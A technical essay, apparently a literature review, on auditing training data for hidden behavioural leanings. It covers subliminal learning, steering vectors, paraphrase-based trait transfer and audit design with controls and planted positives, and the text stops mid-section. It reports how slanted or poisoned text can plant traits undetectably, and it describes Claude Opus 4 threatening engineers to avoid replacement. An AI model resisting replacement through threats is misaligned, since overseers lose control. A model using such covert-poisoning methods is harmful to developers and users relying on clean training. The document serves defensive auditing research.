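# Auditing training data for hidden behavioural leanings: what readers, classifiers and model-based tests can detect

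## Hidden leanings in training text: the terms and the problem

A language model learns its behaviour, as well as its knowledge, from the text its developers train it on. The whole body of text is the corpus, and one item in it, such as a web page or a conversation, is a document. An audit checks the corpus for things the developers would want to know about before they rely on the model, such as private data or copied exam questions. One of the harder things to look for is a leaning, which is a tendency in behaviour (a preference, a value, a mood, a whole personality) that training on the text makes more likely. Some leanings are easy to find because they are explicit in individual documents. Others do not appear in any one document, and someone who reads a few hundred samples may find nothing to object to.

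### How text shapes a model

A language model learns by predicting what comes next. Software first cuts a document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher one. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a document of $T$ tokens it is

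$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no term for what a document is about. A model lowers its loss by predicting the name of a capital city, and it also lowers it by predicting that this sort of writer hedges a lot, or never does.

Developers train models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pre-training, which uses general text such as web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning comes later, uses much less text, often example conversations, and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. The base model is the model just before the training run under audit. Someone auditing a fine-tuning set therefore has a working model to compare against, but this isn't available for a pre-training corpus because pre-training starts from random weights.

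One hypothesis is that the manner of a text about one subject affects a model's behaviour on another because models learn personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. Working out who is speaking makes the next token easier to predict, so pre-training may teach a model to imitate many speakers, and fine-tuning may then assemble the assistant from pieces of them. If this is roughly right, a model that has picked up a speaker's habits from recipes may also have picked up some of the speaker's opinions. Much of the work on hidden leanings relies on this idea, but it is still a hypothesis.

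As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. Some traits correspond, at least approximately, to a direction in the space of those numbers. To find that direction, a researcher runs the model on texts that show the trait and texts that show its opposite, then subtracts the average activations for the second set from the average for the first. The result is called a persona vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, strengthens the trait in the output.

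The essay *Poisoned prose* combined these pieces in a personal experiment. It derived a "paranoia" direction in a 4-billion-parameter model, steered the model along it while the model rewrote short news items, and trained a second model on the output. The model that writes or rewrites the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The student's activations moved in the same direction as the teacher's. The experiment was very small, with about 800 training samples, and it measured only the student's activations, not its behaviour. The essay also claims that nobody reading the rewritten text could spot the slant, but it reports no test with readers.

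### Three ways a corpus can lean

Suppose a corpus makes a model favour trains over planes. The corpus could state the preference openly, as in a document that reads, "Sensible people take the train. Flying is a miserable way to travel." A keyword search would find this document, and a reader would recognise the preference at once.

The corpus could also carry a leaning through selection or framing. For example, it might hold ten thousand accurate news reports about air travel, mostly on delays and lost luggage, and ten thousand accurate reports about railways, mostly on new lines and scenic routes. In these reports, a two-hour wait is "chaos" at the airport but "a pause" at the station. No editor would reject any single report, because the leaning lies in the proportions, and a reader can see it only by knowing what a fair set of reports would look like.

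A corpus could also lean through statistical traces of the model that wrote it. For example, someone might instruct a model to love trains and then have it rewrite soup recipes and notes on tax law. The rewrites mention neither trains nor planes. They differ from ordinary rewrites only slightly, in how often certain words, rhythms and sentence openings occur, and the difference is too small for a reader to notice. A student model trained on this text could still acquire the preference for trains. Experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning have produced effects of this kind.

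Real cases are messier than the trains, including in whether the text states the behaviour openly. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were about to replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that the company later traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Those stories depict the behaviour openly, though nobody wrote them as instructions to a machine. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's evidence. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were falling back on what AIs in stories do. Training on model-written stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents on the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That fits the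 explanation but doesn't prove it, since good stories could help whatever the original cause was. A cleaner test would be to remove the bad stories and pre-train again, but that is expensive.

Framing has better measurements behind it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase or restyle single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and then checked whether the new sentence sounded as certain as the old one. One report had offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation of what the scan showed; the paraphrase simply attributed the finding to the disease. Write $c(x)$ for the certainty that a text expresses. Each rewrite then has a difference

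$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{original}).$$

Averaged over the tasks, $\delta$ differed from zero in 30% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, so the changes did not cancel out, and a student trained on the output could learn the same leaning. In the medical sentences, the effect also grew with repeated paraphrasing. One Claude model had raised certainty in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five.

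Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found something similar in argumentative writing. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by models from three companies. The students made small edits that went in various directions, while all three companies' models made large edits that moved the essays in the same direction. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. A Claude model, asked only to correct grammar, returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. One essay topic is weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, a developer cannot rely on mixing models from different companies to cancel out their slants.

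The hedge missing from the radiology report also shows that the categories overlap. Dropping it changes the framing of one report, and the same change across a million documents affects how often words like "may" appear. The categories are still useful because each kind of leaning needs different evidence. A single document can prove a stated view. Detecting slanted selection or framing requires comparison with other text, and traces of the writer may show up only in statistics or in what a model does after training.

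### Why rewritten text matters

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines synthetic data as text generated by a language model and then used to train the same model or another one. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two ways to make it. A large model can write documents from scratch, or a smaller one can rephrase existing web pages, which costs less and covers more topics because the pages supply them. Rephrased text is harder to audit because its facts come from a human source and are mostly correct, while its wording, emphasis and degree of confidence come from the model.

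Training on rewritten text is now common. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call rewrites "a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora", because computing power for training has grown much faster than the supply of good human text. They estimate which rewrite fraction, the share of training tokens that are rewrites, gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. On general web text, the best fraction rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in the largest, and for mathematics and code it reached 100%. Developers who follow such estimates will use more rewritten text as their models grow.

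Some developers already use a great deal of synthetic training text. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, according to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text. The full training mix was 20 trillion tokens, so the synthetic text made up about two fifths if all of it was used. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI rephrased training data for its model Kimi K2. *It's All Training* (2026) presents an open pre-training corpus that contains no natural text.

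Leanings can spread widely through these documents because so few writers produce them. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had one small model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, turn web pages into tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of questions and answers. It produced 1.35 billion samples, or 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of processor time. In their tests, rewriters larger than about a billion parameters mostly brought no further benefit, so developers have good reason to use one small model for everything. An odd habit in that model could affect over a billion pages, compared with a few hundred for a human author with the same habit.

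Niklaus and colleagues address the risks of training on model output by mixing in original web text. They also note that they filter for no particular topic, so the content stays in line with the source. These are sensible precautions against repetitive text and a skewed choice of subjects, but they would not detect a rewriter that keeps every topic and removes a fifth of the hedges.

### Whether a model rewrote the text, and which way it leans

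An auditor cannot conclude that a text is slanted just because a model wrote it, or safe just because a human did, so authorship and slant need different tests.

Rewriting by a model often leaves marks that anyone can count. When Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs from each of several small models, 7,619 of those from Qwen 3 opened with "Problem:". An auditor who saw that pattern could almost certainly identify the text as the product of one model and one prompt, but would learn nothing from it about the model's politics, mood or other leanings. Model text with subtler marks also seems detectable. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) cites research which found that a trained classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort documents, can still tell model text from human text.

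Even a perfect detector would flag a third of a corpus in which a third of the tokens are rewrites, all of which the developer added on purpose. It would not flag human-written stories about murderous computers. Human and model-written text are also getting hard to separate, because the "natural" web now contains plenty of model output. Roberts and colleagues tried to reduce the amount in one of their experiments by keeping only web pages archived before 2023.

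Finding the direction of a leaning is harder, mainly because direction can only be judged relative to a reference point. Belem and colleagues rewrote texts to shift their certainty, then tested existing classifiers that score the certainty of one text at a time. The classifiers didn't detect the shifts reliably and gave nearly everything a high score. A language-model judge, prompted to compare the original and the rewrite side by side, worked better. Human raters given the same pairs agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so a single reader's judgment isn't a dependable standard either.

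Knowing that a text is a rewrite helps an auditor, because it means that an original exists to compare it with. The instructions for the rewrite would help more, but they are often not included with the data. Doan and colleagues built a set of 1.24 million conversations by having models rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people. The model that wrote the assistant's replies saw a description of the invented user, but the stored conversations leave it out so that a model trained on them learns style from the visible text rather than from a hidden label. Doan and colleagues published the invented profiles and their code. If a supplier withheld these, an auditor would have only the conversations.

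### Accident, intention and timing

Most of the leanings described so far, such as overconfidence in radiology, are accidental. Others are deliberate, and some of those are well meant. Minder and colleagues wanted a model to hold certain values from the start, so they added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents in a pre-training corpus. A model wrote the reflections to follow a published list of values. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how outsiders can try to introduce leanings without permission, by slanting web text that later enters pre-training.

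An auditor can rarely tell from the text alone which of these happened, but the intention behind a leaning affects how they can test for it. When a developer declares a leaning, the auditor knows what to measure. An accidental leaning is undeclared, but the auditor can often reproduce it by running the same rewriter on fresh text. If someone has slanted the data on purpose and kept quiet about it, the auditor has no description to test against and can't be sure that the rewriter provided is the one that was used.

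Before training, an auditor can examine only the documents, with help from other models that can read them. Minder and colleagues, for instance, ran a safety classifier over all of their roughly 500 million documents before pre-training, grading each from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). After training, an auditor can test the model itself and work backwards from odd behaviour to the data that caused it.

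OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. Any single mention was harmless, even charming. Months later, analysts noticed that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The scoring system that OpenAI used to train that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the setting, and the company found many goblins in the model-written examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

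This was about as easy as a hidden leaning gets, because anyone can search for a rare word and OpenAI had all its own records. Finding the cause still took OpenAI several months, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

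## Evidence that rewriting alone can carry a leaning

In experiments since 2025, researchers have given models leanings by training them on text that contains no telltale word. A keyword search, which OpenAI could use to trace its models' mentions of goblins, would not find the source of such a leaning. A model with a known preference writes or rewrites text about something else, and the researchers delete whatever hints at the preference. A second model trained on what remains sometimes acquires the preference anyway. How often this happens depends on the model, the trait and details of training that a supplier may not disclose.

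### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. They gave a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model reads before each request) saying that it loved owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, removed any answer that referred to that preference, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never received the system prompt, but it named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to the summary in Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also carried preferences.

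Besides teachers that liked owls, Cloud and colleagues used teachers that gave malicious answers. According to Scientific American, they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave more unethical and dangerous answers.

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights they share, and treat the teacher's preference as a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's (measured by squared error), its weights change by

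$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. If it starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the guarantee no longer holds. Real training is messier because the student sees only the tokens the teacher sampled and takes many steps.

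Even with a shared base model, many traits fail to transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found the effect in the open model Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). Lists of numbers are also very different from the recipes and news reports in a real corpus.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues moved the experiment to ordinary prose. They used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes magnify things. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. The trait teacher was this model with a system prompt about loving a particular animal, and the neutral teacher was the same model with no system prompt. Both teachers had strict instructions to preserve the meaning ("You are a lens,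 not a filter").

A judge model scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded anything at 0.95 or below. They also deleted paraphrases that contained any word from a list for the relevant animal. The dolphin list included "sea", "swim" and "sonar". When a second judge rescored samples from the dolphin and eagle sets, it rejected only about 2% of what the first had accepted. Many of those rejects were merely clumsy, such as one that began with "Sure!" and another that had the word "pill" twice in a row.

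For each animal, Gisler and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from the trait teacher and another on 10,000 from the neutral teacher. They then asked each student 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times per question. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the animal. The last two rows come from a variant in which the original sentences were insulting to the animal.

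| Animal and source sentences | Before training | Neutral teacher | Trait teacher | Trait minus neutral, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | +19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | +11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl, unrelated | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | +3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
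| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | +2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| Dolphin, insulting | 31.8 | 34.4 | 52.5 | +18.1 (11.6 to 24.6) |
| Eagle, insulting | 14.0 | 13.5 | 26.3 | +12.8 (7.5 to 18.1) |

Training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases raised the eagle's share from 13.6% to 18.9%, although nobody had told that teacher anything about eagles. The share was 16.5 points higher in the trait teacher's student than in the untrained model, and about a third of that rise came from ordinary paraphrasing and fine-tuning. Without the neutral teacher as a control, an auditor would have attributed the whole rise to the hidden preference.

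The effect was strong for two animals, small for elephants and wolves, and possibly zero for owls. In an earlier draft, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, there was also no effect for dogs or flies. Percentage points may understate the smaller effects, because a rare answer has to become many times more common to gain many points. The wolf's share rose by about 60% relative to the neutral student, which is about the same proportion as the dolphin's.

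The insulting sentences pose the biggest problem for auditing by reading. A teacher model that strongly favoured dolphins paraphrased lines such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its student came to favour dolphins almost as strongly as before. A reader of this training set would, if anything, predict the opposite. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the rise.

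The trait teacher sometimes softened the insults. One sentence described dolphins "competing violently for mates", and the paraphrase had them "passionately vying". But Gisler and colleagues found only seven such cases (0.3%) among the accepted dolphin samples they rechecked, and two among the eagle samples. They also compared word counts in the unrelated sets, where the eagle-loving teacher used "decide" 29 times and "countless" 24 times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Neither word suggests an eagle. Each source sentence supplied about ten paraphrases, so one or two source sentences might account for gaps like these, and the researchers ran no significance tests on the counts.

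This evidence has limits. Nobody outside the pipeline checked the paraphrases. The authors inspected samples that the second judge had flagged, but they had no human ratings of fidelity. The two judges' scores correlated at only about 0.5, so "faithful" is a rough label, and subtle differences in meaning could have remained. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of trait. The student trained on the paraphrasing request together with the answer, whereas a developer who pre-trains on rewritten web pages would normally supply just the rewrite.

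The result isn't limited to GPT-4.1 nano. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that preferred tigers paraphrase Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. A second copy trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference.

### A steered rewriter of news

A teacher's leaning can come from steering instead of a system prompt, as it did in *Poisoned prose*, Rohit Krishnan's experiment with a "paranoid" rewriter of news. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and its average reading along the paranoia direction rose by about 0.0025. The students shifted the same way, and Krishnan reports that the shift was statistically significant over several runs.

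The figure of 0.0025 is hard to interpret because the essay doesn't give the range of readings for ordinary text or any figure for the students. The essay also describes no fidelity filter like the one Gisler and colleagues used, so some rewrites may have expressed suspicion openly. If so, the students learned from framing that a reader could have seen. Without a test of behaviour or a test with readers, the experiment is best read as showing that text can carry a steering direction from one model's activations to another's.

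### Ordinary rewriting changes stance too

All these researchers gave their teachers a leaning on purpose. Ordinary rewriters also have leanings, which sometimes show even when they are told to preserve the original. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to personal problems posted on Reddit into five personas. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, and both help the person face the situation and make a decision. An Enabler comforts while avoiding the problem, a Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward, and a Technician gives neutral practical steps.

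One test used 15,705 replies from a model trained to imitate human advice. The open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rewrote each reply, with instructions to change the register but keep the verdict, stance and depth. The register did change. The share of replies with all-caps markers fell from 27.6% to 5.0%, and the median length grew from 51 words to 116. But only 36.5% of the replies kept their persona. Among the Stoic replies, 38% became Healers. Among the Doomer replies, 34% became Healers and 25% became Stoics.

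Many of these rewrites are probably kinder than the originals, and some may be better advice. They also resemble the advice that Olmo, the rewriter, writes on its own. In a separate test, a judge classed 74% of that advice as Healer. A developer who used Olmo to tidy up the prose in a forum archive could end up with a corpus in which hardly anyone gets a blunt answer.

A model judge assigned the persona labels, and such labels are noisy. Two judges classifying the same human replies agreed on only 47% of them. Some of the apparent changes are therefore probably labelling errors, though errors are a less plausible explanation for so many shifts towards comfort. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a student on the rewrites, so the test shows that the text changed, but not how training on it would affect a model. An auditor can find this kind of leaning by comparing each rewrite with its original.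 That makes it easier to detect than the leaning in the dolphin experiment, where the paraphrases had already passed a similar comparison.

### Where a trace might be visible

If a model that favours dolphins paraphrases a sentence about microscopes and the paraphrase affects a student model, the cause must be in the choice of words. Researchers disagree about what in the wording has this effect, and where an auditor should look depends on who is right.

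Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the trace is in the frequencies of particular tokens. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the model computes its next choice from a list of only a few thousand numbers, $h$. Each token $t$ has its own direction $u_t$ and receives the score $u_t\cdot h$. There isn't room for every direction to be independent of the others, so some overlap. If an instruction to love owls shifts $h$ by $\varepsilon u_{\text{owl}}$, the score of any other token changes by

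$$\varepsilon\, u_t\cdot u_{\text{owl}},$$

which is positive for every token whose direction overlaps with the owl's. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. In their Qwen model, "087" was entangled with "owl". The connection also ran backwards: a prompt about loving the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as the favourite animal from 1% to 90%.

On this account, counting tokens could be enough to find a leaning. Zur and colleagues counted them in the number datasets from the original study. For most animals, though not elephants, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's dataset than in the others, often by enough to identify the animal.

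Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. Entangled numbers are usually low-probability tokens, but when Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from producing such tokens, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano only fell from 60% to about 28%, so much of the transfer remained. Blank and colleagues also point out that a student that has learned a preference for cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, as it presumably would if training had only made the word "cat" more likely. It is also unclear what the equivalent of "087" would be in a paragraph of prose.

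Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), looked instead for divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For example, two teachers paraphrasing the same sentence might differ only in that one would choose "quickly" and the other "rapidly". The effect persisted when the researchers removed entangled tokens from the data. It disappeared when they excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss, according to the summary by Nief and colleagues.

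This would make the trace very hard to spot by reading, since a word like "quickly" looks harmless. To find it, an auditor would need access to the teacher and a guess about the leaning, and would have to run the teacher under two different instructions and compare its predictions at each position. No one has shown that divergence tokens explain the paraphrase results, and Gisler and colleagues leave that question open.

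Blank and colleagues asked what the student learns from such tokens, and their answer is a steering vector. Let $h(s,x)$ be a model's activations when it reads system prompt $s$ and request $x$. They compared two averages over many requests:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$
$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

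The vector $v_{\text{teacher}}$ is the shift that the trait prompt causes in the base model, and $v_{\text{student}}$ is the shift that training causes in the student. The two vectors aligned more closely as training went on. For students of a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors caused the effect. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the training data, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they reset the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model's values, the student lost more than half of the acquired preference. They found that a single vector was involved in the tiger paraphrases as well. This seems to be the best-supported account of what a student learns, although it is incomplete. It is compatible with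 Schrodi and colleagues' account of which tokens the student learns from.

Work by Blank and colleagues also partly explains why only some traits transfer. For 16 animals, they measured how far steering could push the base model towards preferring each one, and whether a student learned that preference from numbers. The two measures correlated at 0.75. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn those preferences either. An auditor with access to the base model could use a similar steering test to judge which leanings the model is likely to pick up.

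Students in these experiments learned the steering vector even when it was random and had no visible effect on behaviour. A student of a steered teacher in *Poisoned prose* should therefore shift along the steering direction whether or not it has become more paranoid, so its activations alone can't show whether its behaviour changed.

If the steering account is right, the activations or predictions of the model that wrote the text would show a trace of the leaning, and other models would detect it poorly. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding a trait vector to a model and checking whether the model then predicted slanted text better. The vectors improved prediction most reliably when the same model had written the text. Vectors from the open model OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences written by Qwen.

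The trace is also faint in any one document. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each document $r$ by how much more probable a model finds it under the biased prompt than under neutral ones:

$$G(r)=\log P(r\mid s_{\text{biased}})-\operatorname{average}\,\log P(r\mid s_{\text{neutral}}).$$

For text that the same model wrote under the biased prompt, the expected value of $G$ can't be negative, because it equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. Individual documents can still score above or below zero. In the experiments, a document's score hardly predicted how training on that document alone would move the student (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). The researchers then sorted documents into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group. The groups' average scores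 predicted the students' drift much better (correlations of 0.77 to 0.85).

The leaning may therefore lie in the set as a whole rather than in any single document, which helps explain why readers miss it even though it can still be recovered. For instance, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used only data with a hidden preference for cats and produced a prompt describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

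### When the effect fails

These results come from fine-tuning, and the work on open models relies mostly on an economical form of it called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ directly, LoRA freezes it and learns a small correction,

$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when training changes all the weights. In Qwen, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and eagles, owls and wolves did best at rank 64. Dolphins, which gave the largest effect in the paraphrase experiment, showed none at any rank.

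Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three open models. Pre-training also changes all the weights, so these results give little reason to expect a hidden love of dolphins to pass through a pre-training corpus, though none of the experiments tested this directly. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works, so it is also unclear which kind of training produced their paraphrase results.

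The student's prompt matters just as much. Nief and colleagues trained one student at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. It named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under that prompt, but in only 19.9% under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Another student, trained at rank 8 with the ChatGPT prompt, named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. A tester who used only Qwen's prompt would have missed this student's leaning. Chance also affects the result. Rerunning the same teacher with a different random seed changed the strength of the effect more than rerunning the student's training did, so one batch of text from a biased teacher can pass on the bias strongly while another barely does.

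Transfer between different base models is weaker still. Liu and colleagues found much less transfer than between copies of one model, even when they chose the training examples that were most informative to the student about the trait. In 2025, Draganov and colleagues did transfer preferences between model families, using natural-language answers to everyday requests. But Gisler and colleagues note that associations with the trait remained after filtering, so an auditor would still have something to look for in the text.

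## Designing an audit: the comparison, the controls and the sample size

Before reading any documents, an auditor has to decide which leanings to look for, whether to judge documents one at a time or the corpus as a whole, what to compare the corpus with, and how many mistakes to accept. These decisions have to come first because every large body of text has oddities, and someone who already knows that a rewriter often uses the word "countless" can usually think of a leaning to match.

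### The leaning and the unit

An audit takes the least work when it starts from a specific suspicion, for example that a rewriter makes medical claims sound too certain. The auditor then needs only one readout, a number that software computes for each document. Without a suspicion, the auditor has to list candidates, starting with known habits of the rewriter and traits that would do the most harm in the finished model. Each candidate adds another chance of a false alarm, and the steering test from Blank and colleagues could help by shortening the list.

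The unit to audit, a single document or the whole corpus, depends on how the auditor will use the result. An auditor who wants to delete slanted documents has to judge each one, but one who is deciding whether to accept a supplier's data only has to judge the corpus as a whole. This is often possible even when judging single documents is not feasible.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) shows how a corpus-level estimate works for a different question: how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences ChatGPT had written or substantially changed. Because detectors are unstable on single documents, the researchers didn't classify any reviews. They estimated word frequencies in reviews by people and in reviews that a model wrote from the same instructions. These give each document $x$ a probability $P(x)$ as human text and $Q(x)$ as model text. The estimate is the share $\alpha$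 that makes the whole corpus most probable:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big].$$

An auditor could use the same formula, with $P$ as text from a neutral rewriter and $Q$ as text from a rewriter with the suspected leaning. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, also measured vocabulary across the whole corpus, on the grounds that such estimates stay stable even when verdicts on single documents do not.

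### The reference corpus

An average certainty score of 0.7 means little without a score from another corpus to compare it with. Ordinary web text is easy to get, but it will differ from the suspect corpus in subject, date and format, and any of these can move the score. Using the original texts that the rewriter worked from removes those differences, but the originals haven't been rewritten, and even ordinary rewriting changes a text.

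The best control is the same source text rewritten by a neutral teacher, which is the same model given the same rewriting instructions but without the suspected leaning. The control and the suspect data should then go through the same filters, as in the experiment by Gisler and colleagues, so that quirks of the source sentences and the judging affect both equally.

In their version, only the trait teacher had a system prompt, so some of the change in wording might have come from having any enthusiastic prompt. A stricter control would give the neutral teacher a prompt of the same length and tone about something irrelevant, such as a love of granite.

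Comparing the suspect teacher with a neutral one also can't reveal a leaning that they share. If a model turns blunt advice into comfort whatever its prompt, both sets of rewrites will be comforting and the difference between them will be close to zero. To catch this, the auditor also has to compare the rewrites with the originals.

### Error rates and planted positives

A test can flag a clean document or miss a slanted one, and a threshold that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. How many false positives an auditor can tolerate depends on how common slanted documents are. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) illustrates this with student essays, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose 1% of 10,000 documents are slanted, and a detector flags 95% of slanted documents and 5% of clean ones. It will flag 95 slanted documents and 495 clean ones, so only about 16% of the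 flagged documents are slanted. If half the corpus were slanted, the figure would be 95%.

A detector's actual error rate can also differ from the intended one. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a method for finding synthetic text in training data, reports too many false positives when the threshold was set on the same clean documents used to fit the detector. Setting the threshold on a separate pool of 100 clean documents for each domain brought the false positive rate close to its target. The test was small and most of the text came from templates, but the precaution takes little extra work.

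If an audit finds nothing, the corpus may be clean, or the test may be unable to detect the leaning. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, explains that a classifier with high accuracy proves that two sets of text differ, but one that performs at chance doesn't prove that they are alike, because the classifier may be a poor one. An auditor can check whether the test can detect the leaning by planting positives, which means mixing a known share of slanted documents into clean text and running the same test on the mixture.

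*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is a good model for this, although it tests fine-tuned models and not corpora. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between runs, from 0% to 100%. Kaplan used the run with only correct answers as the reference, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also change behaviour. Kaplan also compared each model with itself, using two independent samples of answers. On questions about self-interest, 2 of the 40 self-comparisons showed a significant difference, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

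The planted doses showed that the test could miss a shift towards self-interest when the model reasoned before answering. In that mode, it detected no shift at any dose up to 75%. With reasoning switched off, the model trained at the 75% dose gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the reference. Without known positives, someone who tested only the reasoning mode would have had no reason to doubt the negative result.

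Both checks also apply to text. The test should find no difference between two random halves of the reference corpus, and it should detect planted documents once their share is large enough. The auditor should report the smallest share that the test reliably detects. The planted documents should also resemble the ones the auditor is worried about, because a test that detects open praise of dolphins may still miss faithful paraphrases written by a dolphin lover.

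### How many documents

The simplest calculation is for a spot check. If a share $p$ of the documents is overtly slanted and a reader recognises every one of them, the chance that $n$ random documents include none is

$$(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad 0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

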